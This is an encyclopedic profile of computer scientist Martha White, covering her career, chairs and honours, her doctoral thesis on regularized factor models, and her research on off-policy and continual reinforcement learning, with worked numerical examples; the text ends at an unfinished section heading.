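# Martha White: career, research and present roles

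## Who is Martha White, and how did her career unfold?

Martha White is a Canadian computer scientist at the University of Alberta in Edmonton. She works on reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. She is an associate professor of computing science and a fellow of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), one of Canada's three national AI institutes, and she holds two federally funded research chairs. She also founded RLCore, an Edmonton company that applies reinforcement learning to water treatment, with two colleagues.

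White's *Curriculum vitae*, which runs to 2025, lists 95 refereed articles, the earliest from 2009. She told Amii (2024) that the question running through her work is "how do you have an agent continually learning in the real world?"

### Reinforcement learning, with a small robot

In *U of A computer scientist considered one of the top 10 AI*, an article in the university's student newspaper, The Gateway, White gave the example of a little robot driving towards a goal. The robot is the agent, the program that observes, acts and learns. After each move it receives a number called a reward. Suppose it loses one point for every move and gains ten for reaching the goal. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing a move in each place. Its value function estimates the total reward still to come from each place if it follows that policy. Three moves from the goal, the value of driving straight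 there is 10 − 3 = 7. If wandering there takes nine moves on average, its value is 10 − 9 = 1. The value of a place therefore depends on the policy, and a robot with good estimates can improve its policy by preferring moves that lead to places with higher values.

At the start the robot knows none of these numbers. It can learn them through temporal-difference learning, correcting each prediction with the next one instead of waiting for the end of the trip. If the robot predicts 4 for its current spot, makes a move with a reward of −1, and reaches a spot for which it predicts 7, the reward and the new prediction add up to 6, so it shifts its old estimate from 4 towards 6. The step size determines how far it shifts; halfway would give 5. Learning is on-policy if the robot estimates the value of the same policy it drives by. It is off-policy if the robot wanders about (the behaviour policy)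 and uses that experience to work out what driving straight (the target policy) would be worth. Off-policy learning is attractive because one stream of experience can teach an agent about many policies in parallel, as Amii's *Martha White* explains. But a wandering robot visits places in different proportions from one that drives straight, and an algorithm that ignores the mismatch can fail badly. White told The Gateway that some widely used algorithms have well-known flaws that can make their estimates keep growing, and that she had developed several new algorithms to deal with this.

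### Student years in Edmonton

White graduated from the University of Alberta in 2008 with first class honours degrees in mathematics and computing science. She began AI research as an undergraduate, drawn to it partly by the mathematics. According to Disruption Magazine's *Martha White*, she became interested in the work of Michael Bowling, an Alberta professor known for programs that play poker, and a conversation with him introduced her to machine learning.

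For her master's degree, from September 2008 to December 2009, she studied how to measure an agent's skill when luck makes the results noisy, as it does in poker. She began her doctorate in January 2010, supervised by Bowling and Dale Schuurmans. Schuurmans, also at Alberta, works on machine learning and optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best-fitting model. A 2009 paper she wrote with Schuurmans and Linli Xu had already received an honourable mention for best paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings.

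White completed her doctorate in December 2014. Her thesis, *Regularized factor models*, is mostly about optimisation and covers ways of approximating a table of data by the product of two smaller tables. She also worked on reinforcement learning during this period. In 2010 she published a paper with Adam White on how confident a reinforcement learning agent should be in its estimates, and in 2012 she published one on off-policy learning with Thomas Degris and Richard Sutton.

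Both of those collaborations lasted. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and The Canadian Press (2026) lists him among the Canadian winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Constantin (2026) reported that he had left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to start his own lab. The new lab, Oak Lab, hopes one day to create an AI agent that runs on 20 watts of power, according to Nichols (2026).

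Adam White finished his own doctorate at Alberta in 2015 and is now an associate professor there, the director of Amii and a co-founder of RLCore. *Adam White's Research Page* lists five papers that he and Martha White published together in 2026.

While a student, White also worked outside the university. From 2010 to 2012 she was on the first technical team of a project to schedule nurses for Alberta Health Services, the provincial health authority. The project grew into a company, PFM Scheduling. She spent the summer of 2012 as a software engineering intern at Google.

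### Indiana, and back to Alberta

In 2014 and 2015, White gave a talk on using data for automated control at eight or more American universities, including Texas and Dartmouth. She accepted an offer from Indiana University Bloomington. According to Disruption Magazine, she liked that the department was growing and enthusiastic about machine learning. She was an assistant professor in the School of Informatics and Computing from 2015 to 2017.

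Much of her work there was building courses. She introduced two, Data Mining and Machine Learning, redesigned the undergraduate specialisation in artificial intelligence, and taught graduate classes on probabilistic methods and on stochastic optimisation (fitting models from noisy samples of data). The US National Science Foundation gave her $174,616 over two years for work on faster reinforcement learning algorithms. By then, most of her papers were also about reinforcement learning.

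She returned to Alberta in 2017 as an assistant professor. The following year NSERC, the federal agency that funds research in science and engineering, funded two lines of work that she has continued since. It gave her a Discovery Grant of $40,000 a year for work on sparse representations, in which only a few of the features that describe a situation are active at once. It also gave her $536,700 over three years to optimise water treatment with reinforcement learning, a project that was under way five years before there was a company.

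The University of Alberta promoted White to associate professor in 2020, and its directory page, *Martha White, PhD*, lists her at that rank. Mario Nascimento, then chair of her department, said in *U of A scientist named one of the world's top AI researchers* (Willis, 2021) that she had set new standards there for research output, teaching and service before she had tenure. He was speaking to the university's own news service and is hardly a neutral judge, but the courses and committees listed in her CV make his remark easy to believe.

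Her CV also lists her as chief executive of RLCore from 2023. In 2026, the company announced a product for water and wastewater plants, according to Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune*.

### Two chairs and a fellowship

White's three titles are easy to confuse because all concern research and two contain the word "chair". She remains a professor at Alberta. The chairs provide money to her or the university and are not separate jobs.

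The larger source of research money is the Canada CIFAR AI Chair. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs the programme with federal funds as part of Canada's 2017 national AI strategy. CIFAR says the programme aims to recruit leading AI researchers to Canada and keep the ones already there. The three national institutes, Amii, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto, nominate the candidates. White was in the first cohort, and Alberta Innovates, a provincial funding agency, lists her as one of four chairs at Amii, out of 29 across the country.

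Brooks (2025) explains in *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* that each appointment brings five years of dedicated funding. White's first term, from 2018 to 2023, was worth $650,000, or $130,000 a year. Sandusky (2024) announced her renewal in *CIFAR welcomes five new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*. Her second term, from 2024 to 2029, is worth $750,000, or $150,000 a year.

Most of this kind of funding pays for people. *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026) mentions support for graduate students and postdoctoral fellows, flexible long-term funding, and collaboration across the country. To bring reinforcement learning into the real world, White said in *Martha White, Amii* (Vollick, 2023), "I need a larger team, and CIFAR funding helps me build that."

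The programme has grown since her first appointment. In May 2026 CIFAR appointed or renewed 42 chairs, including Bowling, Schuurmans and Sutton, which brought the total to 143. The Logic (2026) reported that the round used up the last of the $162.2 million that CIFAR administers, ahead of a new federal strategy. White was not among the 42 because her current term has three years left.

Her other chair is a Tier 2 Canada Research Chair in Reinforcement Learning. It belongs to a separate federal programme that covers every academic field. Tier 2 is the level for emerging researchers. The senior level, Tier 1, pays $200,000 a year for seven years, according to University of Waterloo's *Marina Meila appointed Canada Research Chair in Reliable Structure Discovery* (2026). White's chair brings $600,000 over five years, from 2024 to 2029, but it goes to the university, and only $100,000 of it is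 research funding. Measured by what reaches her lab, then, the CIFAR chair is worth more than seven times as much. (Amii places the appointment itself in 2023. Probably the government named her before the term began.)

The Amii fellowship is membership of the institute, and her CV lists no money with it. Fellows help choose new members and CIFAR chairs. White sat on the nominating committee from 2019 to 2023 and led it for the last two years.

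### Honours

White received her first award as a graduate in 2015, when Alberta's Faculty of Science gave her its Doctoral Dissertation Award for her thesis.

White was named one of "AI's 10 to Watch" in 2020, the honour that newspapers and university pages mention most often. *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, publishes the list every two years. University of Alberta's *Martha White awarded 2020 IEEE AI's 10 to Watch* (2020) reproduces the magazine's selection rules and its reasons for choosing her. Nominees with doctorates had to have earned them in 2014 or later, and White earned hers in 2014. Members of the editorial and advisory boards chose ten people from a pool of just over twenty, weighing scientific quality, reputation, impact, expert endorsement and diversity. They cited her extensions of temporal-difference methods,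 such as off-policy learning and better choice of step sizes, and her earlier work on optimisation for learning from data with few or no labels.

The magazine considered only early-career researchers and selected about half of those nominated. The citation is more informative than her inclusion on the list because it names particular methods and covers both halves of her work.

In 2020 she also received a Killam Accelerator Research Award, worth $75,000 a year for three years. According to *The next big thing* (Lyle, 2020), the award recognizes early-career faculty members for outstanding promise in research output and in the impact of their scholarly work. White said the money would directly fund several of her graduate students. Her CV dates the funding from 2021 to 2024 and also lists a 2022 Research Award from the Faculty of Science.

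Women in AI, an international organisation, named White AI Researcher of the Year for North America in 2023. She shared the title with Marisol Flores-Garrido and Zakia Hammal.

In September 2024 the Royal Society of Canada, the national academy, admitted White to its College of New Scholars, Artists and Scientists. Education News Canada's *Five leading U of A researchers join the Royal Society of Canada* (2024) gives the reason as high achievement early in an academic career. Fellowship of the Society is a separate and more senior distinction. The University of Victoria's *Royal Society of Canada honours five UVic researchers* explains that College members are academics less than 15 years past their doctorates, and reports 436 College members and 2,524 Fellows.

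### Conferences, courses and students

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so the people who organise the reviewing influence what the field reads. White was one of four programme co-chairs for the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), with Shakir Mohamed, Kyunghyun Cho and Dawn Song. The pandemic forced the meeting online at short notice. White says that it was the first machine learning conference to go virtual that year, and that many later ones built on what the organisers had worked out.

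She was then programme co-chair of the first Reinforcement Learning Conference, in 2024, and a local organiser of the second. She has edited papers for the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* since 2022. Two conferences have given her awards for her reviewing.

White has reached her largest audience as a teacher online. In 2019 she and Adam White made a set of reinforcement learning courses for Coursera. More than 80,000 people had registered by the time she wrote her CV, though that figure doesn't show how many finished. The material also became the basis of a new undergraduate course in reinforcement learning that she introduced at Alberta the same year. She also designed the first two courses of the university's machine learning stream, still teaches the second, and has helped to set up a certificate in AI.

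White's grants also pay for students and postdoctoral fellows. Her CV lists 7 postdoctoral fellows, 15 doctoral students and 38 master's students, some supervised jointly with colleagues. Eight people appear twice because they stayed with her from the master's degree to the doctorate, so the 60 entries cover 52 people. Ten of the doctoral students had finished by 2025. Among the former postdoctoral fellows, Yash Satsangi became an assistant professor at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, and Ajin George Joseph became one at the Indian Institute of Technology in Tirupati.

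## What did her doctoral thesis on regularized factor models show?

White's thesis showed that many learning algorithms developed separately solve versions of the same optimisation problem. It also gave a way to solve some of those versions exactly, where earlier methods could stop at a poor solution. The second result is more original but covers far fewer cases.

### One problem behind many algorithms

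White (2014) began *Regularized factor models* by observing that researchers kept inventing the same algorithms. Simultaneous linear predictions and redundancy analysis, both from psychology, are equivalent to reduced rank regression, from statistics. Isomap, Laplacian eigenmaps and locally linear embeddings, which reduce data to fewer dimensions, are variants of an older method called kernel principal components analysis. This duplication makes it hard to choose an algorithm, and researchers may never apply an improvement in one to the others.

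Her common form is:

minimise L(CΦ; X) + R(C, Φ) over C and Φ

X is the data, a table with one column per sample. For example, a column might hold the differences between one patient's height and weight and the averages. C, the basis, holds k patterns. Φ, the representation, holds the amount of each pattern in each sample. If the only pattern is "10 cm taller and 8 kg heavier", a patient with a 2 in Φ should be 20 cm taller and 16 kg heavier than average. The loss L measures how far the product CΦ is from the data, and the regularizer R penalises or forbids factors with unwanted properties.

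The loss corresponds to an assumption about the noise in the data (normally distributed noise gives squared error), and the regularizer expresses what one believes about the factors before seeing any data.

With squared error, a fixed k and no regularizer, the solution is principal components analysis, the standard way to summarise many measurements by a few. If every column of Φ must also contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros, the solution is k-means clustering, which sorts data into k groups. Each sample matches exactly one column of C, and the best choice for that column is the average of the samples assigned to it. White's summary table has 19 rows of methods that fit the form.

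Learning from labelled examples can also be written as a factor model. Ordinary regression predicts a target y from an input x. *Optimal Reverse Prediction* (2009), by Xu, White and Schuurmans, instead predicts the inputs from the targets. With one input and one target, both measured from their averages, the usual slope is Σxy/Σx² and the reverse slope is Σxy/Σy². Multiplying the reverse slope by Σy²/Σx² recovers the usual one. Regression is then a factor model in which Φ is already known, because it holds the targets. If the targets are missing, the learner has to find Φ as well, and the problem becomes clustering or principal components analysis. White and Schuurmans extended the argument to nonlinear predictors and a much wider family of losses in *Generalized Optimal Reverse Prediction* (2012).

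Singh and Gordon had proposed a unification of almost the same form in 2008, and White described hers as "a modest generalization". Her greater emphasis on regularizers made the new algorithms possible.

### Why the problem is hard

The problem is difficult because C and Φ are both unknown and are multiplied together, which makes it non-convex. In the smallest case, the data is the single number x = 1 and the goal is c × φ = 1. The pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly, but their midpoint, (0, 0), does not, because its product is 0. In a convex problem, any point between two perfect solutions would also be perfect.

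Convexity matters because in a convex problem every local minimum, a point that no small change can improve, is also a global one. In a non-convex problem, a method that only moves downhill can get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. The usual approach was to alternate between finding the best Φ for a fixed C and the best C for a fixed Φ. Each step is easy, but the result can depend on the starting point. In the one-number case with a small penalty on size, starting at c = 0 gives φ = 0, which gives c = 0 again, so the method stays there.

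White also objected on practical grounds that when a researcher changes a setting and the results improve, there is no way to tell whether the new setting is better or the algorithm reached a better local minimum.

### The convex reformulation

Her remedy, developed with Schuurmans and others, was to stop looking for the two factors separately. It has three steps.

1. Replace CΦ with a single unknown, Z, and leave the number of patterns k open. The loss is convex in Z.
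2. Work out the penalty on Z that the regularizers imply. This is the cost of the cheapest pair of factors whose product is Z. For a broad class of regularizers it is a norm, a measure of size that is always convex.
3. Find the best Z, then split it back into C and Φ.

In the one-number case, suppose the penalty on the factors is ½(c² + φ²). For a given product z = cφ, the penalty is smallest when both factors have size √|z|, and it then equals |z|. With a loss of ½(1 − z)² and a penalty weight of ½, the problem is to minimise ½(1 − z)² + ½|z|, and the only solution is z = ½. The factors are then both about 0.71 or both about −0.71, and the choice no longer matters because both pairs give the same z.

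For tables of numbers, the same penalty on the factors leads to the trace norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values. Any table is a sum of simple tables, each built from one pattern, and the singular values are the strengths of those patterns. Suppose the data X has singular values 3 and 1, the loss for an approximation Z is ½‖X − Z‖² (half the sum of the squared errors), and the penalty has weight 1. Subtracting 1 from each singular value, without going below zero, gives the best Z, with singular values 2 and 0. Its loss is 1 and its penalty is 2, for a total of 3, compared with 4 for keeping the data unchanged and 5 for setting everything to zero.

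The second pattern is gone, so Z has rank one and can be built from a single column of C and a single row of Φ. Nobody had to choose that rank in advance. However, the penalty also shrinks the surviving pattern from 3 to 2, and a user who wants exactly five patterns has to adjust the penalty weight until five remain.

The final step can sometimes be done with a simple formula. For cases without one, White and her co-authors built up the factors one column and row at a time, reweighting all of them after each addition.

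### Three applications

The first application was multi-view subspace learning, which looks for a few shared patterns behind two kinds of data about the same thing, such as two photographs of a face. The classical method, canonical correlation analysis, relies on squared error, so a few badly corrupted values can distort its results. In *Convex Multi-view Subspace Learning*, White, Zhang and colleagues (2012) gave each view its own basis with its own size limit and found a convex form that accepts other losses.

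They tested the new method on a database of 28 people in nine poses, using two fixed lighting conditions as the two views. They left one view clean, corrupted 5% of the pixels in the other, and asked each method to reconstruct both. The new method's signal-to-noise ratio was on average ten times that of a simpler method that treats the two views as one long list of pixels. The simpler method's error was ten times higher on the clean picture but three times lower on the corrupted one, so the new method's advantage came from changing the clean picture less. White wrote later in the thesis that single-view learning often did almost as well. The evidence against alternating is stronger. On synthetic data with weak penalties, alternating stopped at objective values more than twice as high as the convex method's.

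Her second application was semi-supervised learning, which uses many unlabelled examples to improve on a few labelled ones. She offered two approaches. The first uses reverse prediction for all the data. Its loss splits into a part that depends on the labels and a part that needs only inputs, so extra unlabelled data makes the estimate of the second part more reliable without changing the first. But she had no convex version of it, and the algorithm she ran optimises an approximation. The second approach treats inputs and labels as two views and learns a shared representation. It is convex, but has no guarantee that unlabelled data helps.

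White compared the convex approach with four competitors on six data sets. Five had 10 labelled examples each, and the sixth, a synthetic one, had 40. Averaged over five random splits, the convex method made the fewest errors on all six. On the Ionosphere data it misclassified 24.3% of the unlabelled examples, against 33.5% for the next best method. On others, such as the COIL data (38.8% against 41.4%), the gap was small compared with the variation between splits. She reported every method at its best setting, because ten labels are too few to choose settings reliably, so a user with ten labels might get worse results.

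The third application was forecasting. An autoregressive moving average (ARMA) model predicts the next value of a series from its recent values and recent random shocks. The learner can't observe the shocks, so it has to estimate them together with the coefficients that multiply them, which again gives a product of two unknowns. White's version adds a second source of noise, so that the shocks no longer have to equal the prediction errors, and then applies the trace norm. It finds the global solution of this relaxed problem, but the classical problem remains hard.

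For each of five settings, she generated 100 series, trained the models on 200 points and tested them on the next 100. Her method had the lowest mean squared error in all five. With six variables its error was 1.29, and the best competitor's was 1.63. With fifteen variables its error was 15.7, while no competitor beat 21.2, the error from always predicting the average. On real sea surface temperatures, her method was only slightly ahead. Its error was 1.53 in the Pacific and 0.80 in the Atlantic, compared with 1.71 and 0.85 for a plain autoregressive model, which has no shocks in it, and the standard errors were about 0.3 or more. The synthetic results are therefore good evidence that the algorithm works when the data really comes from an ARMA model, but the ocean results are weak evidence that it forecasts better in practice.

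### Where the method stops

The norm in step 2 exists for a broad class of regularizers, but computing it can be intractable. White identified five choices for which computing it is practical. In the table, the p-norm of a list raises the absolute values to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root, so the 2-norm is ordinary length. The q-norm does the same with q.

| Penalty on Φ | Limit on each column of C | Norm on Z |
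|---|---|---|
| Sum of the rows' lengths | Length | Trace norm |
| Sum of the rows' p-norms | Sum of absolute values | Sum of the rows' p-norms |
| Sum of absolute values | q-norm | Sum of the columns' q-norms |
| Sum of absolute values | Separate norm limits for two views | For each column, the larger of the two views' scaled norms, added up |
| Sum of the rows' lengths | Separate length limits for two views | The largest of a family of weighted trace norms |

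All three applications rely on the first and last rows of the list. In the second row, C can be the identity matrix and Φ can be Z itself, so the factorisation adds nothing.

The third and fourth rows were meant for sparse coding, which describes each sample with only a few patterns from a large dictionary. The exact solution was useless here because it stores every sample of Z, rescaled, as its own pattern. Bach and colleagues had noticed this in 2008 for unlabelled data, and White and her co-authors found that adding labels did not fix it. This negative result is one of the more valuable in the thesis because researchers who used alternating methods had been getting other, less obviously trivial answers and could not see that the problem was in the objective itself.

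The two halves of the thesis also leave a gap between them, because k-means fits the common form but isn't covered by any of the five choices. White left clustering as an open problem. Her last chapter lists models that don't fit the form, or don't fit it yet. Some probabilistic models also learn the shape of the noise. Tensors, which are tables with three or more dimensions, make many of the calculations intractable. Deep neural networks have multiple layers, and the form can describe only one.

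She raised two other problems that are relevant to her later career. Her algorithms process the whole data set at every step, so each step gets slower as the data grows. She also knew of no theory showing that these low-dimensional representations improve prediction.

### Co-authors, and what lasted

Most of the results came from joint papers, all co-written by Schuurmans. Linli Xu led the 2009 paper on reverse prediction, which received the honourable mention. The general convex method appeared in a 2011 paper led by Xinhua Zhang, with Yaoliang Yu and Ruitong Huang; White was third of five authors. She led the two 2012 papers and the forecasting paper, which she wrote with Junfeng Wen, Bowling and Schuurmans and presented at the 2015 AAAI conference. White acknowledges the collaboration in her thesis, saying that she "co-developed" the reformulation.

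White continued some of this work directly. In *Identifying global optimality for dictionary learning* (2016), Le and White returned to the question of when a learned dictionary is certain to be the best one. In 2017 White published another paper with Schuurmans on multi-view factorisation, for systems that change over time.

The link to reinforcement learning is sparse coding. Le, Kumaraswamy and White (2017), in *Learning Sparse Representations in Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Coding*, used it to learn features for estimating the value function of a fixed policy. They proved that all the problem's local minima are global, which gives the same assurance that making the problem convex would have. They also found that the features had to be learned using the prediction targets, since ordinary sparse coding of the observations did worse. Their features outperformed many versions of tile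 coding, a standard method that covers the space of situations with fixed, overlapping grids.

In her later work, White kept her interest in representations and her habit of asking whether an algorithm really solves the problem it is given, but she mostly left the convex reformulation behind. A reinforcement learning agent receives its data one step at a time and cannot keep re-solving a problem over everything it has seen. White studied sparse features for choosing actions in *The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), with Vincent Liu, Kumaraswamy and Le, and by 2021 she was publishing on how to learn such features online, as the data arrives.

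## What has she contributed to reinforcement learning, and with whom?

In reinforcement learning, White has worked longest on off-policy learning, in which an agent learns about one policy from data produced by another. She has helped design algorithms that stay stable in this setting. More recently she has also worked on continual learning, especially on how to test agents that are meant to learn for as long as they run. She did nearly all of this work with other people. Her CV lists 30 papers with Adam White, almost a third of the total. It lists only five with Sutton, but two of those introduced new algorithms for off-policy learning.

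### Why off-policy learning can diverge

Temporal-difference learning corrects one estimate using another. If two situations share features, raising the estimate for one also raises the estimate for the other, so the agent can keep moving its target away as it updates toward it.

Sutton, Mahmood and White's *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) gives an example with two states and one adjustable number, θ. The single feature is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so the estimated values are θ and 2θ. Every reward is zero, so the correct θ is 0. The discount is 0.9, so a reward counts for 90% as much if it comes one step later. The behaviour policy moves to either state with equal probability, so it spends half its time in each. The target policy always moves to the second state.

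Suppose θ is 10 and the step size is 0.1. The agent learns only from moves that the target policy would make, and it gives each one double weight because the behaviour policy makes them half as often. When it moves from the first state to the second, its estimate is 10 and the new target is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so it raises θ by 1.6. When it stays in the second state, its estimate is 20 and the target is 18, so it lowers θ by 0.8. Both moves are equally common, so θ rises, and the next rise is bigger because the errors are proportional to θ. A smaller step size slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

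An agent that followed the target policy would be safe, because it would enter the second state, stay there, and lower θ at every step. But the off-policy agent keeps returning to the first state, where it raises θ again.

### Emphatic temporal-difference learning

Sutton, Mahmood and White kept the ordinary update but varied its strength from step to step. They based the strength on how much time the agent would spend in each state if it started wherever the behaviour policy had taken it and followed the target policy from then on. In the example, the agent would be in the first state only if it started there, so that state gets a weight of 0.5. The second state gets 0.5 for starting there plus 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on for later steps, which comes to 9.5.

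Whether learning is stable depends on a weighted sum over the states. Each state contributes its feature times the difference between that feature and 0.9 times the next state's feature. If the sum is positive, the average update moves θ towards the right answer, but if it is negative, θ grows without limit.

| State | Contribution before weighting | Weight without emphasis | Weight with emphasis |
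|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 × (1 − 1.8) = −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 2 × (2 − 1.8) = 0.4 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Weighted sum | | −0.2 | 3.4 |

The agent doesn't know these weights in advance, but it can estimate them with one running number, F, by which it multiplies each update:

F now = 0.9 × ρ × F before + 1

Here ρ is the probability of the last action under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. In the example, ρ is 2 for a move to the second state and 0 for a move to the first. F is therefore 1 whenever the agent has just moved to the first state. If the agent then moves to the second state three times in a row, F rises to 2.8, 6.04 and 11.9.

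The three authors proved that the average update is stable for any problem with finitely many states and actions, if the value estimate is a weighted sum of features and the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action the target policy would take. Huizhen Yu built on this to prove that the estimates converge if the step size shrinks appropriately. Earlier "gradient" methods were also stable and took about as little computation, but unlike the emphatic method, they needed a second set of learned parameters with its own step size.

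The emphatic method's known drawback is high variance. Ten moves in a row to the second state happen about once in a thousand tries, and they multiply the initial emphasis by 1.8 ten times, or about 357. In the two-state problem, the average of F stays finite while its variance grows to infinity. In 50 simulated runs, ordinary off-policy learning diverged every time. Most of the emphatic runs quickly approached zero, but a few jumped far away before returning. Sutton and colleagues suggested capping F, which would limit the jumps but bias the estimates.

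Ghiassian, Rafiee and Sutton found a similar trade-off in *A First Empirical Study of Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning* (2017), which used Mountain Car, a standard test problem about driving an underpowered car up a hill. The emphatic method settled at a lower error than ordinary temporal-difference learning, but it was significantly slower in the off-policy version. The stability result is strong, but it doesn't by itself make the method the best choice in practice.

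### From evaluating a policy to improving one

White has worked on improving policies as well as evaluating fixed ones. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Degris, White and Sutton, 2012) introduced the first off-policy actor-critic algorithm. In an actor-critic agent, the critic estimates values, and the actor uses those estimates to adjust the policy's parameters.

The actor should move its parameters along the gradient, the direction that most increases the policy's average value. The gradient has two parts. The first reflects how changing the policy changes which action the agent takes now, and the second reflects how it changes what each action is worth, because the agent will follow the new policy afterwards. The second part is hard to estimate from another policy's data, so Degris, White and Sutton left it out. They offered proofs that this was safe, and their algorithm outperformed three others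 on three benchmark problems.

One of the proofs contained an error, and the three published an erratum limiting the result to tabular policies, in which each state has its own parameters. This is a serious restriction because most practical policies share parameters between states. Other researchers had meanwhile built on the same approximate gradient, including David Silver and colleagues in their Deterministic Policy Gradient method.

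White returned to the problem with Ehsan Imani and Eric Graves. In *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings* (Imani, Graves and White, 2018), they derived the exact gradient for any differentiable policy. It differs from the 2012 algorithm's approximate gradient only in weighting each state by its emphatic weight instead of by how often the behaviour policy visits it.

Their counterexample shows why this matters. An agent starts in state S0 and moves to S1 or S2, where it acts once more and finishes. The actor can't tell S1 and S2 apart, so it has to choose the same action in both. Action A0 is better in S1 and A1 is better in S2, but A0 is the better single choice overall. The behaviour policy chooses A1 three quarters of the time, so it reaches S2 three times as often as S1.

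The 2012 method gives S1 little weight and starts to favour A1 in both states. This makes S1 less valuable, so the actor also learns to avoid S1 from the start and ends up taking A1 everywhere. In the experiment, the actor began close to the best policy, taking A0 90% of the time, but the approximate gradient led it to a worse one.

Emphatic weights account for how the target policy reaches each state. For that initial policy, and with no discounting, S1 has a weight of 0.125 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.575 and S2 has 0.375 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.425. S1 now outweighs S2, and the exact gradient led the actor to the best policy. Deterministic Policy Gradient also went wrong in a continuous-action version of the problem.

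These tests favour the exact gradient partly because they are tiny, and in the clearest comparison the researchers supplied the true values. Estimating the weights is hard because the estimates multiply many probability ratios together, which brings back the variance problem, and assume a fixed target policy although the actor changes it at every step. In an 11-state version, the algorithm did worse with estimated weights than with exact ones, and with continuous actions it couldn't beat Deterministic Policy Gradient. However, Imani and colleagues found that a compromise between the old and new weights could reach the best policy in the three-state problem. White published another paper on the algorithm in 2023, with Graves, Imani and Raksha Kumaraswamy.

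To her credit, she helped find a counterexample to her own earlier method. The 2018 theorem gives the correct gradient, but an agent still needs a reliable way to estimate it.

### Gradient methods for neural networks

White has also worked, often with Adam White and Andrew Patterson, on the gradient methods that emphatic learning was meant to simplify. Ordinary temporal-difference learning treats its target as fixed, even though the target depends on the same parameters as the prediction. Gradient methods account for this dependence. In the two-state example, the average errors are 0.8θ and −0.2θ, so a method that reduces their squares must move θ towards zero.

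The agent needs the square of the average error but sees only individual errors. If the error from one state is 3 half the time and −1 the other half, the square of the average is 1, but the average of the squares is 5. A mathematical identity solves this problem. For any x, the largest possible value of 2xh − h² is x², which occurs when h equals x. The agent can therefore learn a second function, h, that predicts its average error, and use it to correct the main update. Patterson, Adam White and Martha White used this identity in 2022 to extend gradient methods to neural networks.

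That work used only one-step predictions, so information about a reward had to travel back through the value estimates one step at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (2025) extended it to many steps. The paper replaced the one-step target with a λ-return, a weighted average of targets that use the rewards from one step, two steps, three steps and so on before relying on a prediction. With λ = 0.5, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The agent can compute the λ-return from stored experience, or it can keep an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent situations, and use each new error to correct the value estimates for all of them at once. White wrote the paper with Esraa Elelimy, Brett Daley, Patterson, Marlos Machado and Adam White.

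They built one algorithm of each kind:

- **Gradient PPO** learns from stored experience. It replaces the value estimates in PPO, a widely used method for learning policies. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, it significantly outperformed PPO in two environments and did about as well in two others.
- **QRC(λ)** uses eligibility traces and learns from each observation as it arrives, without storing past experience. It did significantly better than StreamQ, a recent method for the same setting, in every environment of MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games.

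These results are better evidence of practical value than the emphatic experiments because they use neural networks and standard benchmarks. However, of the several versions the researchers compared, the one that consistently did best uses a correction that treats h as already accurate, which introduces bias. A more direct version, which should converge to a local optimum of the objective, performed worse.

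### Tuning an agent that never stops learning

Off-policy algorithms let an agent learn more from its experience, but they aren't enough to keep it learning for years. White worked on that problem earlier with Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab with Sutton in 2026. Their *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning* (2019) used meta-learning, or learning how to learn, to find features suited to continual learning.

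Her recent papers on continual learning focus more on method. They follow several papers she wrote with Adam White and others on how to run reinforcement learning experiments, including *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* and a benchmark for choosing settings across environments, both from 2024.

In *Position: Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2025) objected to how researchers usually tune hyperparameters, the settings a designer chooses in advance, such as the step size. Researchers run the agent for its whole lifetime with each combination of settings and report the best result. On Atari games, for example, they might test every combination for 200 million frames and then report performance over 200 million frames. Nobody can do this with an agent in the real world, because its whole lifetime would have to pass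 before its designers could choose the settings.

The group set out its alternative in an earlier version, *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2024). Designers may tune the agent's settings using only k percent of its lifetime. They then fix those settings and run the agent for the full lifetime, during which it can keep learning.

They tested this on DQN, a well-known agent that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action and has more than 14 hyperparameters. In one environment, a game of catching falling objects, two entries of the agent's observation swapped places every 10,000 steps. The agent ran for 10 million steps, and the researchers tuned it on 100,000 (1%) of them. Its performance collapsed after the tuning period, even though that period had included ten swaps.

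The same thing happened in a pole-balancing task whose rules never change, so a changing world can't be the whole explanation. Part of the explanation is that 1% tuning favors settings that help an agent learn fast at first but harm it later. In the catching game, it selected a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate chosen with full-lifetime tuning. In pole-balancing, it selected a tenth as much random exploration.

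The researchers anticipated the objection that settings chosen on a short run will naturally suit a short run. They tried three rules for picking the best settings, including one that ranked them by their worst run, and none prevented the collapse. They also added techniques designed to preserve a network's ability to learn, and several of these did well under the same restriction, which shows that the test can distinguish between agents and isn't impossible to pass.

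However, it doesn't yet rank techniques consistently. Layer normalization, which rescales the activity within a network, was the most reliable technique in pole-balancing but failed in Jelly Bean World, an endless grid where the rewards for some items keep switching. Keeping the network's weights near their starting values worked best there, but made another agent worse at a simulated walking and running task. The right k also depends on the agent and the environment. Mesbahi and colleagues set k to 20% in Jelly Bean World so that the agent would see both sets of rewards during tuning.

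### What should count as success?

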